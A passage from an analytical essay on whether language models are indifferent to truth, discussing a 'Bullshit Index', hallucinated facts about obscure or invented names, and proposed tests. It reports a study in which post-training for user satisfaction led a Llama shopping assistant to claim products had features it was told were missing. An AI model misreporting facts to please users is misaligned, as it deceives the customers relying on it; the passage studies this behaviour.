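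The reply about motives is mostly a dispute about a word. The Glasgow philosophers defined soft bullshit as needing no motive, a definition readers can accept or reject. The compass comparison is more helpful because it also suggests where a model will fail. Near the magnetic poles, a compass is a poor guide to geographic north because magnetic and geographic north can lie in very different directions. Similarly, familiarity is a good guide to existence for most well-known names, but a poor one for fictional characters and obscure villages.

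Another philosopher has proposed a definition of bullshit that doesn't involve attitudes. On this view, a machine bullshits if it answers a factual question before anything has checked whether the answer is true. Whether a system bullshits therefore depends on how it is built. A chatbot that looks up every title before listing it isn't bullshitting, even if the catalogue contains a mistake. It is less clear whether an internal recognition signal could count as such a check, but it would at least have to affect what the model writes.

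Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference directly. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's internal belief, taken from the probabilities it gives in a multiple-choice question, with what it then claims:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that a statement is true and whether the model claims that it is. An honest model with mistaken beliefs scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, since its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1.

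Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that here rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing, the model still claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

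Part of the rise in the index may be response bias. Suppose the average belief behind a model's "yes" claims is one standard deviation higher than the average behind its "no" claims. If half of its claims are "yes", the index is 0.50. If 90% are "yes" and the gap in belief stays the same, the index is 0.70. A title-game player that accepts nearly everything would score badly for the same reason, even if it could tell real titles from fake ones well. Still, a model that says a product has a feature after being told the feature is missing does show the kind of disregard for truth that Frankfurt described. The experiment is good evidence that post-training can produce this disregard, but it used products described in the prompt, so it doesn't show how often a model ignores its own memory of a name.

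### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations agree about Marie Curie, so a useful test needs harder cases:

| Explanation | Obscure real name and equally fluent fake | Recognised name without recallable facts | Newly taught name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Tells them apart only if it has met the real name more often | Calls it real and may invent details | Calls it real after enough repetition, even without facts |
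| Limited self-knowledge | Tells them apart if it has stored facts about the real one | Calls it real but declines to give details | Answers about the facts it was taught and declines others |
| Shameless guess | Describes both, with more internal doubt about the fake | Invents details, with internal doubt | Invents facts it wasn't taught, with internal doubt |
| Indifference | Describes both equally readily | Invents details whatever its internal state | Invents facts it wasn't taught, whatever its internal state |

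Researchers have partly tested the first case. In Brzezinka's Polish models, probes could usually separate obscure athletes from well-formed fakes, yet the models almost never abstained on either. That counts against self-knowledge that controls the answer, and it fits indifference or shameless guessing. To decide between those two, researchers would need to check whether the models' internal uncertainty was greater for the fakes they described, and whether it affected what they wrote.

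The evidence on names that a model recognises but lacks facts about comes from a few prompts, including one in which Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. These examples suggest that a correct verdict reflects familiarity with a name rather than the model's awareness of what it knows, but they are too few to show how common the failure is. A tester could find more such names in bibliographies and medal tables, which mention people many times but state almost nothing about them, and count how often the model declines to give details.

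The documents in the grafting study both repeated the newly taught names and gave facts about them, so the successful teaching doesn't favour either explanation. The study also measured whether models took the entities to be real, but not what they would say about them. It would be easy to ask the trained models for something the documents never stated, such as the street where an invented company has its office. A model with some knowledge of its own limits should say it doesn't know, even though it is 98% sure the company exists.
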